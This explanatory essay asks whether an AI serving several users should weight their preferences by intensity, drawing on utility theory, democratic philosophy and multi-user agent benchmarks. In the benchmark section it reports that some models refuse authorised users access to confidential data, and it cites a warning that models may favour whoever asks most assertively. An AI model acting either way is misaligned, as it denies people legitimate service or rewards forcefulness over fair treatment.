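# Whether an AI Serving Many Users Should Weight Preferences by Intensity, and Whether Intensity Can Be Observed

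## What is preference intensity, and when does an AI have to weigh it?

Preference intensity is how much more a person wants one option than another. Economists and philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether such a quantity exists, whether anyone can measure it, and whether it should affect decisions that several people share. Designers of artificial intelligence now face the same questions, because a single AI system often serves many people who want incompatible things. The system can give each user's ranking or vote the same weight however strongly the user feels, or it can weight each preference in proportion to its strength.

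The two rules give different results in a small example. Five colleagues share an AI assistant, which must place one lunch order for all of them. The choices are pizza, Thai food and salad, and each colleague has scored all three.

| | Pizza | Thai | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Caro | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Eli | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 26 | 0 |

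Suppose for now that the scores are true and on a common scale, so that one point means the same strength of preference for Ana as for Dev. Pizza wins a majority vote by 3 to 2, but Thai has the higher total score, 26 to 15. This is because Dev and Eli would each gain 10 points from getting Thai instead of pizza, while Ana, Ben and Caro would each lose 3, or 9 in total.

Intensity does not always change the result. The assistant can rule out salad without weighing intensity, since all five colleagues like Thai better. If Dev and Eli had each scored Thai at 4, pizza would have won the sum, 15 to 14, as well as the vote. The two rules disagree only when that score is above 4.5. So the assistant has to weigh intensity when its users' wishes conflict, one outcome binds all of them (five separate orders would avoid the conflict), and the smaller side cares enough to make up for its numbers. The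 last condition is a problem because the assistant cannot tell from the votes whether it holds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists five common ways to handle conflicting preferences, including adding scores and counting votes. A third is to treat every conflict as a draw, which is in effect what people do when they ask only whether a change helps someone and hurts nobody. By that test, the five colleagues could rule out salad but couldn't choose between pizza and Thai, since switching from either to the other hurts somebody. The test also lets a small loss to one person cancel a large gain to another. The last two ways are to weigh everything by feel, which is practical but doesn't guarantee consistency from one lunch to the next, and to talk until somebody's preferences change.

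### What choices reveal about one person

The table contains two kinds of information. Ordinal information is the order in which a person ranks the options, and the vote on lunch used only this. Ana ranks pizza above Thai and Thai above salad. The numbers 5, 4.9 and 0, or 900, 3 and −7, would express that order as well as 5, 2 and 0 do. Cardinal information, which the sum used, is the size of the gaps between options once a zero point and unit are chosen.

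Preference scores like Ana's are usually compared to temperatures in Celsius. The difference between 41°C and 43°C is the same as the difference between 27°C and 29°C, but 40°C is not twice as hot as 20°C, because the zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Likewise, it is meaningful to say that Ana's gap between pizza and Thai is one and a half times her gap between Thai and salad, but not that she likes pizza two and a half times as much as Thai, even though her scores for them are 5 and 2.

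Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and others doubted that anyone could learn about the gaps. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, illustrates the doubt with drinks. If someone who is offered tea or coffee takes the tea, they prefer tea to coffee. A choice between coffee and milk then shows the next step of their ranking. But it is unclear how such choices could show that the person's utility for tea is twice their utility for coffee. (Utility here is a number that represents how much a person prefers an option; whether it also measures the person's welfare is disputed.) According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists John Hicks and Roy Allen went further in the 1930s and argued that economics should do without cardinal utility.

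Choices between gambles offer a way round the difficulty. The philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out the idea in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, refined it in 1944. For Ana it goes as follows. Set her favourite option, pizza, at 1 and her least favourite, salad, at 0. Then offer her either Thai food for certain or a ticket that yields pizza with probability *p* and salad otherwise. When *p* is close to 1 she takes the ticket, and when it is close to 0 she takes the Thai food, so somewhere in between there should be a point at which she has no preference. For Ana that point is 40%. The utility of Thai food is then whatever makes the two sides equal:

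$$u(\text{Thai}) = 0.4 \times u(\text{pizza}) + 0.6 \times u(\text{salad}) = 0.4$$

Multiplying all three numbers by 5 gives the scores in the table. These scores also predict Ana's choices. A coin flip between pizza and salad is worth 2.5 on her scale, so she should prefer it to a guaranteed Thai meal, which is worth 2.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for anyone whose choices among gambles meet certain conditions. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. Every option between the best and the worst must have a point of indifference like Ana's 40%. The person must accept an equally good gamble in place of an option wherever that option appears, and must judge a gamble whose prizes are further gambles by its overall odds. Of two gambles with the same two prizes, they must prefer the one with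 the better chance of the better prize. Real people often break these conditions, if only by answering the same question differently on two occasions, so anyone who uses the method on real choices has to allow for error.

A deeper objection is that Ana's 40% came from choices under risk, so it reflects her feelings about risk as well as food. If she hated uncertainty, she might demand an 80% chance of pizza before giving up a sure Thai meal. The method would then put Thai at 4 and shrink her gap between pizza and Thai from 3 to 1, though she might enjoy all three meals exactly as much as before. *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020), a paper in economic theory, raises this worry and does without cardinal utility. It instead compares gaps directly, such as whether a person's preference for apples over berries is stronger than their preference between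 two other items. Ana could say that the step up from Thai to pizza matters more to her than the step up from salad to Thai. Her answer would order the gaps without giving their sizes, which is less than gambles are meant to provide, but her feelings about risk would no longer distort it.

Even a perfectly consistent Ana leaves two things open. Her choices among gambles stay the same if someone adds 100 to all her scores, and they stay the same if someone multiplies all her scores by 7. In general, if *u* represents her preferences, so does

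$$u' = a\,u + b \qquad (a > 0)$$

The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but the ratio between Ana's two gaps, 3 to 2, stays the same under every such change. Dev has only one gap, between Thai and everything else, so no gamble over the three lunches could reveal anything about its size. The 10 in the table is stipulated, and Dev's choices would fit a 1 just as well, which matters a lot when adding Dev's score to Ana's.

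### Three separate questions

Choosing Thai food based on the table requires three assumptions. The first is that intensity exists within a person, so that Ana's preferences have gaps between them as well as an order. The second is that Ana's gaps can be compared with Dev's. The third is that a larger gap deserves more weight in the decision. These assumptions can fail separately, though people often argue about them as a single issue. An economist can apply the gamble method to each colleague in turn and still hold that there is no fact about whether Dev's gap is larger than Ana's. Someone who believes in one person, one vote can accept that Dev cares far more than Ana does and still think that Dev gets one vote. Someone else might think intensity should count, perhaps because equally large interests deserve equal consideration whoever has them, but settle for a vote because no trustworthy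 comparison is available.

*Remarks on interpersonal utility theory* (1974) opens with another lunch, in which all three assumptions seem to hold. Two children have to share one can of soup, either clam chowder or tomato. Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive. His sister Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and indifferent to the chowder. The children agree on chowder, and the narrator thinks they have compared their preferences correctly. The narrator adds that a stranger couldn't judge this, because Adam's loathing of tomatoes might only express a wish to frustrate his sister. His mother and sister know that his disgust is genuine.

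This is a persuasive argument that people sometimes compare intensities correctly, but the example is among the easiest of its kind. With one child on each side, a vote would have tied, so intensity only had to break the tie, whereas among the five colleagues it would have to override a majority. Both children also accepted the result, so nobody disputed that the stronger preference should prevail. And the family is confident because they live with Adam, while an assistant that knows Dev from a few lines of text is much closer to the stranger's position.

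Intensity also differs from urgency, stakes and authority, which often accompany it. Urgency is the importance of a person's need by a standard that others can accept, so a colleague with a nut allergy has an urgent claim about the sauce even if she treats it as unimportant. Stakes are what a decision will change for a person, which may be far more or far less than their feelings suggest. Authority is a person's standing to decide, such as a manager's control of the lunch budget, and it does not increase with how strongly the manager wants a particular lunch.

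### Where AI systems meet the problem

The setting that affects the most people is the training of a single model whose default behaviour all users share. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict those judgements as a single score, called the reward, and the developers then train the language model to give answers with a high reward. Annotators may disagree because they want different things. For example, one may want a blunt answer and another a cautious one. The reward then resolves the disagreement the same way for all users. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) observes that the usual procedure treats such conflicts as noise around a shared truth. The procedure therefore sets a trade-off between competing values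 but hides the rule used to set it.

A comparison label records which answer an annotator preferred, but not by how much. *MixDPO* (2026), a paper on modelling the strength of preferences in training, notes that even methods meant to serve people with diverse values generally assume that everyone's preferences are equally strong. A further difficulty is that most of the people affected provide no labels, because developers apply what they learn from a small sample of annotators to all the other users.

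A shared assistant has the opposite problem: few people, all of them known, and a decision that they will notice. The colleagues' lunch belongs here, as does an assistant that helps a family plan a holiday, an example from *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write the assistant's task as a weighted sum. Leaving out the private information and the rank that their version attaches to each user, the assistant should choose the action *a* that achieves

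$$\max_{a}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,U_i(a)$$

where $U_i(a)$ is the utility of the action for user *i*, $w_i$ is a priority weight from outside, and rules on precedence and access to information limit which actions are open. With every weight at 1, this is the sum that chose Thai food. Intensity and authority enter the formula at different places: Dev's craving makes $U_i$ large, and a manager's rank makes $w_i$ large. But only the product of the two affects the choice, so doubling a person's weight has exactly the same effect as doubling all of that person's utilities. Anyone who wants to give extra weight to strong feeling without also giving it to rank has to know where each number came from. Yang and colleagues test cases in which weights follow rank and cases in which they are equal, with the utilities fixed in advance too, and they leave more general ways of combining preferences to future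 work.

An AI may also have to divide something scarce among its users, such as clinic appointments, computing time or desks by the window. *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* deals with problems of this sort, in which the designer of a matching platform knows people's rankings and something about how strong their preferences are. Suppose two people each need a desk and both prefer the window to the corridor, but one wants the window badly and the other only slightly prefers it. Whoever gets the window, swapping desks would please one person and displease the other. The rankings are identical, so they give no reason to choose either assignment, and the two claims differ only in intensity.

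## What do shared AI assistants do now when their users disagree?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, resolves conflicting instructions by authority and timing rather than by votes or intensity of preference. Its chain of command starts with fixed rules that nothing can override, followed by OpenAI's instructions for a particular product, the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and default guidelines that give way to context. A higher-level instruction overrides a lower-level one, and a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same level.

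All users share one level, so the chain, applied literally to the lunch order, would favour whoever typed last. If Ana writes "order pizza" and Dev then writes "order Thai", the assistant orders Thai. If the messages are reversed, it orders pizza. It wouldn't matter that Ana has two colleagues on her side, or that Dev cares more. The rule makes sense for one person, whose latest instruction usually reflects what they now want, but Dev's message doesn't mean Ana has changed her mind.

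A model might well behave less mechanically than this, because OpenAI also asks it to consider the intent behind instructions, and colleagues in a chat often state wishes rather than give orders. A developer can also replace the default by instructing the model to take a vote, follow the manager or favour whoever cares most. That instruction would outrank anything the five colleagues wrote.

These rules date from October 2025, and OpenAI has revised the document since. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for December 2025 and August 2026 don't concern disagreement among users. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which tracks software releases, lists another revision on October 29, 2026. That revision covers human intent, oversight, memory and personalization, among other topics, so it may have changed the rule about later messages.

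For a while OpenAI also offered a shared assistant for groups. *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) presented a conversation that people could join through an invitation link, and suggested using it to find a restaurant that suits everyone or to settle a friendly debate. The announcement explains how ChatGPT decides when to speak and when to stay quiet, but it gives no rule for choosing between members who want incompatible things. Members could add their own rule through the chat's custom instructions.

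ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory in a group chat. Even if Dev had spent a year telling ChatGPT how much he loves Thai food, it would not have used that information when the group was choosing lunch. This protects Dev's privacy, but it means the assistant has to judge how strongly each of the five people feels from a few lines of chat.

In TechRadar's *ChatGPT enters the group chat globally*, a reporter testing ChatGPT's group chats held a partly staged debate about which film to watch. ChatGPT suggested genres and narrowed the choice using what people said they wanted. It seems to have looked for common ground rather than weighed one side against the other, though a single staged debate is weak evidence. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join a new group chat since July 9, 2026. Existing chats still work in most places for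 now, but are read-only in the UK.

### Tests that fix the weights in advance

Researchers who test shared assistants have to be more explicit than this, because they need an answer key. Yang and colleagues built theirs on the weighted sum from the previous section, $\sum_i w_i U_i(a)$. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, has three tasks, and each one fixes the weights differently:

- In the first, simulated employees send an assistant conflicting instructions. Each employee has an authority level, from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive, and a higher level beats any number of conflicting requests from below.
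- In the second, the assistant guards confidential information such as a salary database. A list of authorised people decides who may see it, and rank is irrelevant.
- In the third, the assistant schedules a meeting. Everyone has equal weight, but a time is acceptable only if every required participant can attend.

None of these tasks requires the assistant to find out how much anyone cares. The chief executive's preference overrides an intern's, whether the intern is pleading desperately or making a passing suggestion. The benchmark measures whether a model can apply a rule for several users, which it would need to do before it could apply a rule about intensity.

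For the first task, the researchers score which requests the model accepts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|\text{accepted} \cap \text{valid}|}{|\text{accepted}| + |\text{valid}|}$$

If three requests are valid and the model accepts those three plus one that it should have refused, it scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 3), or 86%. A second score records whether the model then carries out the accepted requests correctly. These are the results for six of the 26 models, in percent:

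| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 68.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 23.0 |

The best models almost always pick the right requests when they have been told whose instructions take priority. The meeting task is harder, even though it has no hierarchy among users, and even GLM-5.3 fails one time in five. On the salary database task, several models protect confidential data partly by refusing users who are authorised to see it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for serving authorised users.

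Disagreement itself seems to make some models worse at following instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 86% of accepted requests correctly when the users' instructions were compatible and 62% when they conflicted. To test whether the conflicting cases were harder for other reasons, Yang and colleagues gave four models the top-ranked user's request on its own. This raised one model's accuracy by 11 points and another's by 6, made no clear difference to a third, and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 7.

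In the equivalent check for meetings, the researchers kept every calendar and constraint the same but had a single organiser speak for all the participants. The results were more consistent, with success rising by 15 to 32 points for all four models. So a large part of the difficulty is keeping track of who wants what, which comes before deciding whose wish should prevail.

Another check shows that a model can add its own weights to the ones it is given. The researchers gave the most authority to the person with the most junior job title, and the instructions explained that authority came from owning the task. Three of the four models did as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower, apparently because it still deferred somewhat to senior titles. If an office told such an assistant to treat everyone equally, the manager's lunch preference might still count for more.

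Yang and colleagues also warn that a model with no explicit rule for conflicts may favour whoever words a request most assertively. That would be a crude form of intensity weighting, since it would reward a forceful style whether or not the person cared more. Their main experiments don't test whether this happens. They vary rank, job titles and how the transcript labels each speaker, but never compare forceful and mild versions of the same legitimate request. The closest test is a version of the salary task in which unauthorised users apply pressure, but the assistant should refuse those users however hard they push.

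### A test that scores strength of preference

Strength does affect the answer key in a travel-planning benchmark. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GroupTravelBench*, wrote 650 tasks in which an assistant plans a trip within China for a group of two to six people. A language model plays each traveller from a hidden table of preferences, and every preference has one of four levels:

| Level | How the simulated traveller might express it | Points if the plan includes it |
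|---|---|---|
| Must | "I must take a flight" | +2 |
| Prefer | "If possible, I would prefer to fly" | +1 |
| Avoid | "I'd rather not, but I can live with it" | −1 |
| Reject | "Absolutely not" | −2 |

A plan that leaves the item out scores 0 at every level, so ignoring a "must" forfeits two points but incurs no penalty. The travellers never name the levels, so the assistant has to infer them from tone. It also has to ask questions, because travellers speak up only when the assistant addresses them or when one of their strong preferences is under threat.

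Each traveller's points add up to a utility $u_i$. The benchmark then calculates two scores for the group of $N$ people:

$$\text{Group utility} = \frac{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_N - S}{N} \qquad \text{Group fairness} = 100 \times \frac{\text{lowest } u_i}{\text{highest } u_i}$$

$S$ is a penalty for splitting up the travellers. Each time the assistant divides them into smaller groups, $S$ grows by one less than the number of groups, so a split into two adds 1 point and a split into three adds 2.

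Suppose that, of the five colleagues ordering lunch, Ana, Ben and Caro would "prefer" pizza and Dev and Eli "must" have Thai. Pizza earns 3 points, or 0.6 per person. Thai earns 4 points, or 0.8 per person, so the minority's stronger preferences prevail. Either way, somebody gets nothing and the fairness score is 0. Two separate orders would earn 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 points, or 1.2 per person, with a fairness score of 50.

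This is intensity weighting, and it assumes that "must" expresses the same strength of preference whoever says it. If all five colleagues say "must", pizza wins by 6 points to 4, the same result as a simple vote. Dev may still care far more than Ana, but their preferences would get equal points. The assumption is harmless for simulated travellers, because they have no feelings that the points could misrepresent. Real people use words like "must" differently, and they would have a reason to use them more often if they knew how the scoring worked.

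The scale also counts a strong wish at most twice as much as a mild one. In the original lunch table, Dev's gap between Thai and pizza was 10, more than three times Ana's gap of 3. If two more colleagues scored the options as Ana did, Thai would still win on the original scores, 30 to 25. But pizza would win 5 to 4 if each gap of 3 became a "prefer" and each gap of 10 a "must".

The formulas also weight people in less obvious ways. Points accumulate over wishes, so a traveller who lists ten "musts" can contribute up to 20 points, while one who lists three can contribute only 6. People with more requests therefore have more influence, even if they care no more about the trip as a whole. The fairness score is a ratio, so it depends on where zero is set. Utilities of 2 and 4 give a fairness of 50, but adding 10 points to both would raise it to 86 without changing anything about the trip. The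 score is meaningful only if, for every traveller, a plan that grants none of their wishes and breaks none of their taboos really has zero value.

When a traveller who insisted on flying agrees to take the train, the benchmark rewrites that traveller's table so that the train can earn the full 2 points. The traveller then counts as completely satisfied despite having given way. This rewards an assistant for finding the most accommodating member of the group. Cheng and colleagues limit each traveller to two concessions so that an assistant can't ask the same person to yield on everything.

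None of the nine models tested did well. The best overall, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, recovered 64% of the travellers' preferences, and no other model recovered more than 31%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also had the highest group utility, at 10.5 points per person against 7.2 for GPT-5.1, and the highest fairness score, at 54, which means that the worst-off traveller typically got about half as many points as the best-off. No model had more than 12% of its itineraries pass all the checks on schedules, hotels, opening hours and costs, so most of these points come from trips that nobody could have taken as planned. The results don't show how well models judge the strength of preferences. A model has to find out what people want before it can weight it, and eight of the nine missed most of it.

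### Importance inferred from circumstances

In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), simulated users show how much something matters through reasons rather than tone. In one of the paper's four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs, and each user conveys importance only through deadlines and consequences.

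In one scenario, four users share a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a language model produces), but together they want 288 million. Nadia's jobs provide evidence for an executive launch review on Monday, and she warns that every missing result will leave a question open there. Viktor needs his for the final version of a paper. Omar's are routine checks, and he is happy to drop as many as necessary. Rosa's are for an experiment that she hasn't scheduled yet, and Friday would be fine.

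In the previous section's terms, these messages describe stakes more than intensity. Nadia explains what will happen if her jobs fail and leaves the assistant to judge how much that matters compared with Viktor's paper. The researchers had their own ranking of the users' priorities, with values attached, which the models never saw. They scored each outcome by the total value of the finished jobs, as a share of the best achievable total.

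The study compared a single agent serving all users with a team of agents, one per user, that could exchange messages. The table gives average scores, as a percentage of the best achievable, for two Anthropic models. The release queue is a second setting, in which four programmers want their changes merged into shared software before a deadline.

| | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
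| Computing budget, Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
| Computing budget, Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Release queue, Claude Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
| Release queue, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |

Teams of agents that couldn't communicate did far worse on the computing budget, at 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5, partly because many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

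In a third setting, similar to the colleagues' lunch, groups share a food order with a spending cap or a booking whose cost they must divide, and one user makes an explicit request. For instance, a diner with coeliac disease asks the group not to buy the certified gluten-free item for him, so an assistant that bought it because it thought he needed it would override his stated wish. A single agent honoured such requests about twice as often as a team of agents did.

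The teams often failed because an agent placed the order before reading the message that contained the request, not because something else outweighed the user's wish. Teams honoured the request in 56 to 68% of cases when it reached the agent in time, but in only 19 to 36% when it didn't.

The release queue gives the most direct evidence that a model can rank several people's claims. In one scenario, four people each have a change waiting, and there is time to merge only three. Priya's change closes a security hole that the company will announce the next morning, Elena's unblocks two customer launches on Monday, Noah's stops a fault that colleagues have to clear up every few days, and Owen's corrects some examples for a tutorial due later in the month. Across scenarios of this kind, Paliskara and colleagues checked whether the more valuable change in each pair of merged changes had gone first.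 It had in 97 to 100% of pairs with one agent for everyone, and in 19 to 49% with separate agents. A random order would put the more valuable change first in about 50% of pairs.

The near-perfect score came from claims that were easy to rank. Few people would dispute the researchers' order, which put a security hole above a tutorial. The instructions also told the agent to merge the most valuable set of changes, so the result shows that models can rank people's stakes when asked, but not whether they would do so unasked. Hearing everyone's case was also not the only way to get a good result. In the hardest scenario, Opus 5 teams went from 65% of the best achievable value to 97% once every agent knew the release manager's order of priority.

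The exact weights made little difference to the comparison between one agent and many. Paliskara and colleagues call their values somewhat arbitrary, so they rescored the same runs with 1,000 random sets of values that kept the order of priorities. The number of scenarios the single agent won hardly changed. That is encouraging if an assistant can't learn precise intensities, but ranking Nadia's jobs above Omar's still requires a comparison between people.

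Some of the added instructions allowed agents in the release queue to use how promptly or insistently someone asked as evidence to correct their estimate of what the work was worth, but barred them from moving the work up the order for that reason alone. This rule was added along with other advice, so its separate effect is unknown.

The researchers also measured how evenly the four-user groups shared the computing budget, using an index that the computer scientist Rajendra Jain and colleagues proposed in 1984. If $x_i$ is how much of their goal user $i$ achieves, the index is

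$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i x_i^2}$$

The index equals 1 when all $n$ users do equally well. Among four users, it falls to 0.5 if two get everything and two get nothing, and to 0.25 if only one gets anything. Opus 5 spread outcomes more evenly than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models. The comparison excludes runs in which nobody achieved anything, because the index is undefined for them.

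Users' own messages sometimes support an uneven split. Dividing the budget equally would give each of the four researchers 25 million tokens. By their own estimates, that would complete 13 of Nadia's 40 jobs, 13 of Omar's, and 4 of Viktor's 10, and leave Rosa's project unfinished. Putting Nadia first would complete all 40 of her jobs and 5 of Viktor's. Omar and Rosa would get nothing, but both had said they could wait.

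## Should a stronger preference count for more than a weaker one?

An assistant that finishes all of Nadia's jobs and none of Omar's treats them unequally, but most people would probably call that fair because Nadia has more to lose. Utilitarians have long defended this kind of inequality, even though their best-known slogan sounds like a rule for giving everyone an equal vote. *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one* (Guidi, 2008) traces the slogan in its title from Jeremy Bentham, to whom John Stuart Mill attributed it, to later economists. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill took it to mean that one person's happiness counts for exactly as much as another's, provided the two are equal in degree. On that reading, each unit of happiness counts for one, so a person with more happiness at stake gets more weight. The economist Francis Edgeworth, who also thought happiness was measurable,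 used this reasoning to argue strongly for inequality. If some people get more happiness than others from the same income, maximizing total happiness requires giving them more.

The philosopher Peter Singer restated the idea as the principle of equal consideration of interests. TheCollector's *What is Peter Singer's Principle of Equal Consideration?* quotes the requirement that an interest be "given the same weight as the like interests of any other being". This implies that unlike interests get different weights, and Singer accepts in *All Animals are Equal* that equal consideration may lead to different treatment. According to Oxford University Press's summary of the essay, the greater suffering takes priority whenever interests conflict. Someone who gives their only painkiller to the guest with a migraine rather than the guest with a sore finger has considered both guests equally. The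 same reasoning supports adding up the scores in the lunch table, a rule that the economist John Harsanyi backed with a theorem in 1955.

So "equal consideration" can mean equal weight for each person or equal weight for each unit of interest. The colleagues get pizza if we count people and Thai if we count points. Ana can object to adding up points because it gives Dev more than three times her influence, and Dev can object to a vote because it gives a point of his loss less than a third of the weight of a point of hers.

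People who start from the principle of equal consideration of interests reach opposite conclusions about equal power. Thomas Christiano, a theorist of democracy, argued that the principle requires equal power over matters that people can only decide together. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, reply that when people have unequal amounts at stake, equal power lets smaller stakes override larger ones.

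### The case for an equal say

Singer has also defended the equal vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* sets out his 1973 argument that people who insist on their own way of arranging a shared life are each claiming, in effect, to be its dictator. These claims can't all succeed. An equal say is a fair compromise because everyone gives up the same amount.

This is compatible with what he wrote about animals. The principle about interests helps identify the better outcome, and the equal vote settles who decides when people disagree about which outcome is better. Ana could believe that lunch should go to whoever cares most and still refuse to let Dev, or an assistant, judge who that is.

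Christiano's later work gives a reason for her refusal. People are biased and often wrong about their own interests and other people's, and they have a basic interest in being able to see that others treat them as equals. Anyone can count five votes, but Ana can't check whether Dev's 10 is really a 10. This is a good argument for voting while measurement is poor, but it would weaken if measurement improved. Niko Kolodny's argument would still hold with better measurement, because it concerns social status. He argues that people with more power to use force on others stand above them socially. But Kolodny is writing about states, and it is hard to believe that Ana becomes Dev's social inferior because the group ordered his curry.

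Another argument for ignoring intensity doesn't depend on status. The Rae–Taylor theorem shows that majority rule gives everyone the highest expected utility in a choice between two options when each person is equally likely to favour either. Suppose five colleagues have tastes that vary independently from day to day. Under majority rule, Ana gets her way whenever at least two of the other four agree with her, which happens on about 69% of days. If the colleagues took turns choosing for everyone, she would get her way on only 60% of days. But this calculation ignores anything the group learns about intensity on the day. The colleagues could all do better if each gave way when they cared little in exchange for getting their way when they cared a lot. Schemes that give everyone an equal budget of votes to spread over many decisions are based on this idea.

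Opponents of weighting also worry that it rewards people with strong feelings. *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy* similarly warns that people with intense preferences and abundant resources easily hijack institutions meant to encourage deliberation and bargain for what they want. An office lunch involves little money, but patience and free time are resources too, and some people are far more willing than others to argue in a group chat. Even if everyone were honest, someone who felt strongly about everything would keep winning. Philosophers call the extreme case a utility monster.

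Finally, a decision procedure should be acceptable to the people who lose. *How to Justify Democracy to the "Constant Losers"* (Su, 2019) cites the legal scholar Lani Guinier's view that democratic fair play encourages people to take part because it rewards winners and is still acceptable to losers. This standard doesn't clearly favour voting. Ana could accept "Dev wanted it much more" as a reason for losing, since she would want the same treatment when she cared more. Dev might find it harder to accept going without so that three people could have a slightly nicer lunch. "Acceptable" also can't mean that every loser endorses the rule, because groups disagree about rules too.

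### Dahl's apathetic majority

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl considered a vote in which just over half the people slightly prefer one policy and the rest very strongly prefer another. He thought that people who found majority rule reasonable when both sides cared equally might find it intolerable in this case, and that probably nobody would recommend majority rule for every situation.

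According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of students' notes on the book, Dahl examined the American institutions that supposedly protect intense minorities, including judicial review and the equal representation of states in the Senate. He concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem, and he didn't propose a weighted vote. He thought that broad agreement on values protects minorities by removing the most damaging options before anyone votes. The five colleagues rely on something similar, since none of them would propose a restaurant where Eli can't eat anything.

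Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, begin their reply with a case much like the lunch order. Two married couples have finished dinner and could play bridge, see a film, listen to chamber music or sit and talk. Three of them don't much mind which. Mr Smith is tired and has had chamber music on all afternoon while working. He prefers to talk and would join in anything else only grudgingly. Kendall and Carey write that some theorists would find it both fairer and more expedient to let him have his way.

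Kendall and Carey treat fairness and good relations as separate questions, and they criticise Dahl for conflating them. They say he abandons majority rule in the hard case by appealing to stability rather than giving an ethical reason. They make a similar complaint about Henry Mayo, a political scientist who conceded that it would offend common sense and fair play for a lukewarm majority to overrule passionate dissenters. They say his only justification was that such a case would hardly ever arise. Morgan also objected to Dahl's refusal to deal with the ethics, and found Dahl's doubts about the basis for judging intensity peculiar.

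Kendall and Carey argue that intense preferences should not prevail just because they are intense. They think intensity matters because people have to go on cooperating, and that the most a well-built political system can do is help each side predict correctly how the other will react. They doubt that surveys asking whether people agree "strongly" or "mildly" measure anything useful for that purpose. People also can act against their strongest wishes. They describe a man who wants above everything to disappear and start again, but goes home to his family out of duty.

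If Kendall and Carey are right, the assistant should consider what Dev will do if he loses, and how much he wants Thai food matters only as a clue to that. This may be a sensible way to keep a group together, but it is unfair to people who lose gracefully. If Dev and Eli care equally, but Dev hides his disappointment and Eli sulks all afternoon, Eli's preference gets more weight.

The two men also thought apathy could be useful. They pictured politics as a contest in which people who care about an issue argue their case to a jury of people who don't. By that reasoning, a sixth colleague who is fasting might be the best person to choose the restaurant.

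### Weighting by stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give that colleague no vote. Their principle is that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes, so people with nothing at stake should have no formal power. A stake is the difference a decision makes to someone's interests, in the broad sense of how well their life goes, so feeling strongly about a decision is not enough to give someone a stake in it. Equal votes are a special case, suitable for national elections because citizens' stakes are roughly equal. The principle also fits other familiar practices, such as towns deciding local matters and individuals deciding what to believe and where to live.

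The principle has a mathematical counterpart. Let $I_i(x)$ measure how well option *x* serves person *i*'s interests, and let *f* be an increasing function that can flatten out, so that a gain matters more when it goes to somebody who is badly off. In a vote between *x* and *y*, each person's vote has the weight

$$w_i = \left|\,f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))\,\right|$$

Option *x* wins if the weights of its supporters add up to more than the weights of its opponents. Since each weight is the amount that a person stands to gain or lose, this happens exactly when

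$$\sum_i f(I_i(x)) > \sum_i f(I_i(y))$$

If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the weighted vote picks the option with the higher total benefit. It also can't produce a cycle, in which pizza beats Thai, Thai beats salad and salad beats pizza, as majority votes sometimes do.

The weights must be recalculated for each pair of options. Dev's vote has a weight of 10 between pizza and Thai but no weight between pizza and salad, because he gets nothing from either. The choice of *f* can also change the result. If *f* is the square root, Thai beats pizza when Dev and Eli score it above about 1.5, instead of 4.5, because pizza leaves them with nothing while Thai still gives the others something. This calculation requires a score of zero to mean that a person gets nothing, which choices among gambles can't establish.

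Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people still need to vote when their stakes are known, because knowing how much a decision affects someone doesn't reveal which option they prefer. An assistant could learn from five users' calendars that Dev and Eli will be eating in the office until evening while the others have only a quick lunch before leaving. It would then know whose lunch mattered more, but not what anyone wanted to eat. If the weights come from facts like these rather than from what users say about themselves, nobody can gain by voting insincerely between two options.

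The lunch table doesn't contain enough information to apply this view, because it doesn't show why Dev and Eli score Thai at 10. If they have a craving, all five colleagues may have much the same stake in an ordinary meal, and pizza should win. If the pizzeria has nothing they can eat, their stakes are much larger and Thai should win.

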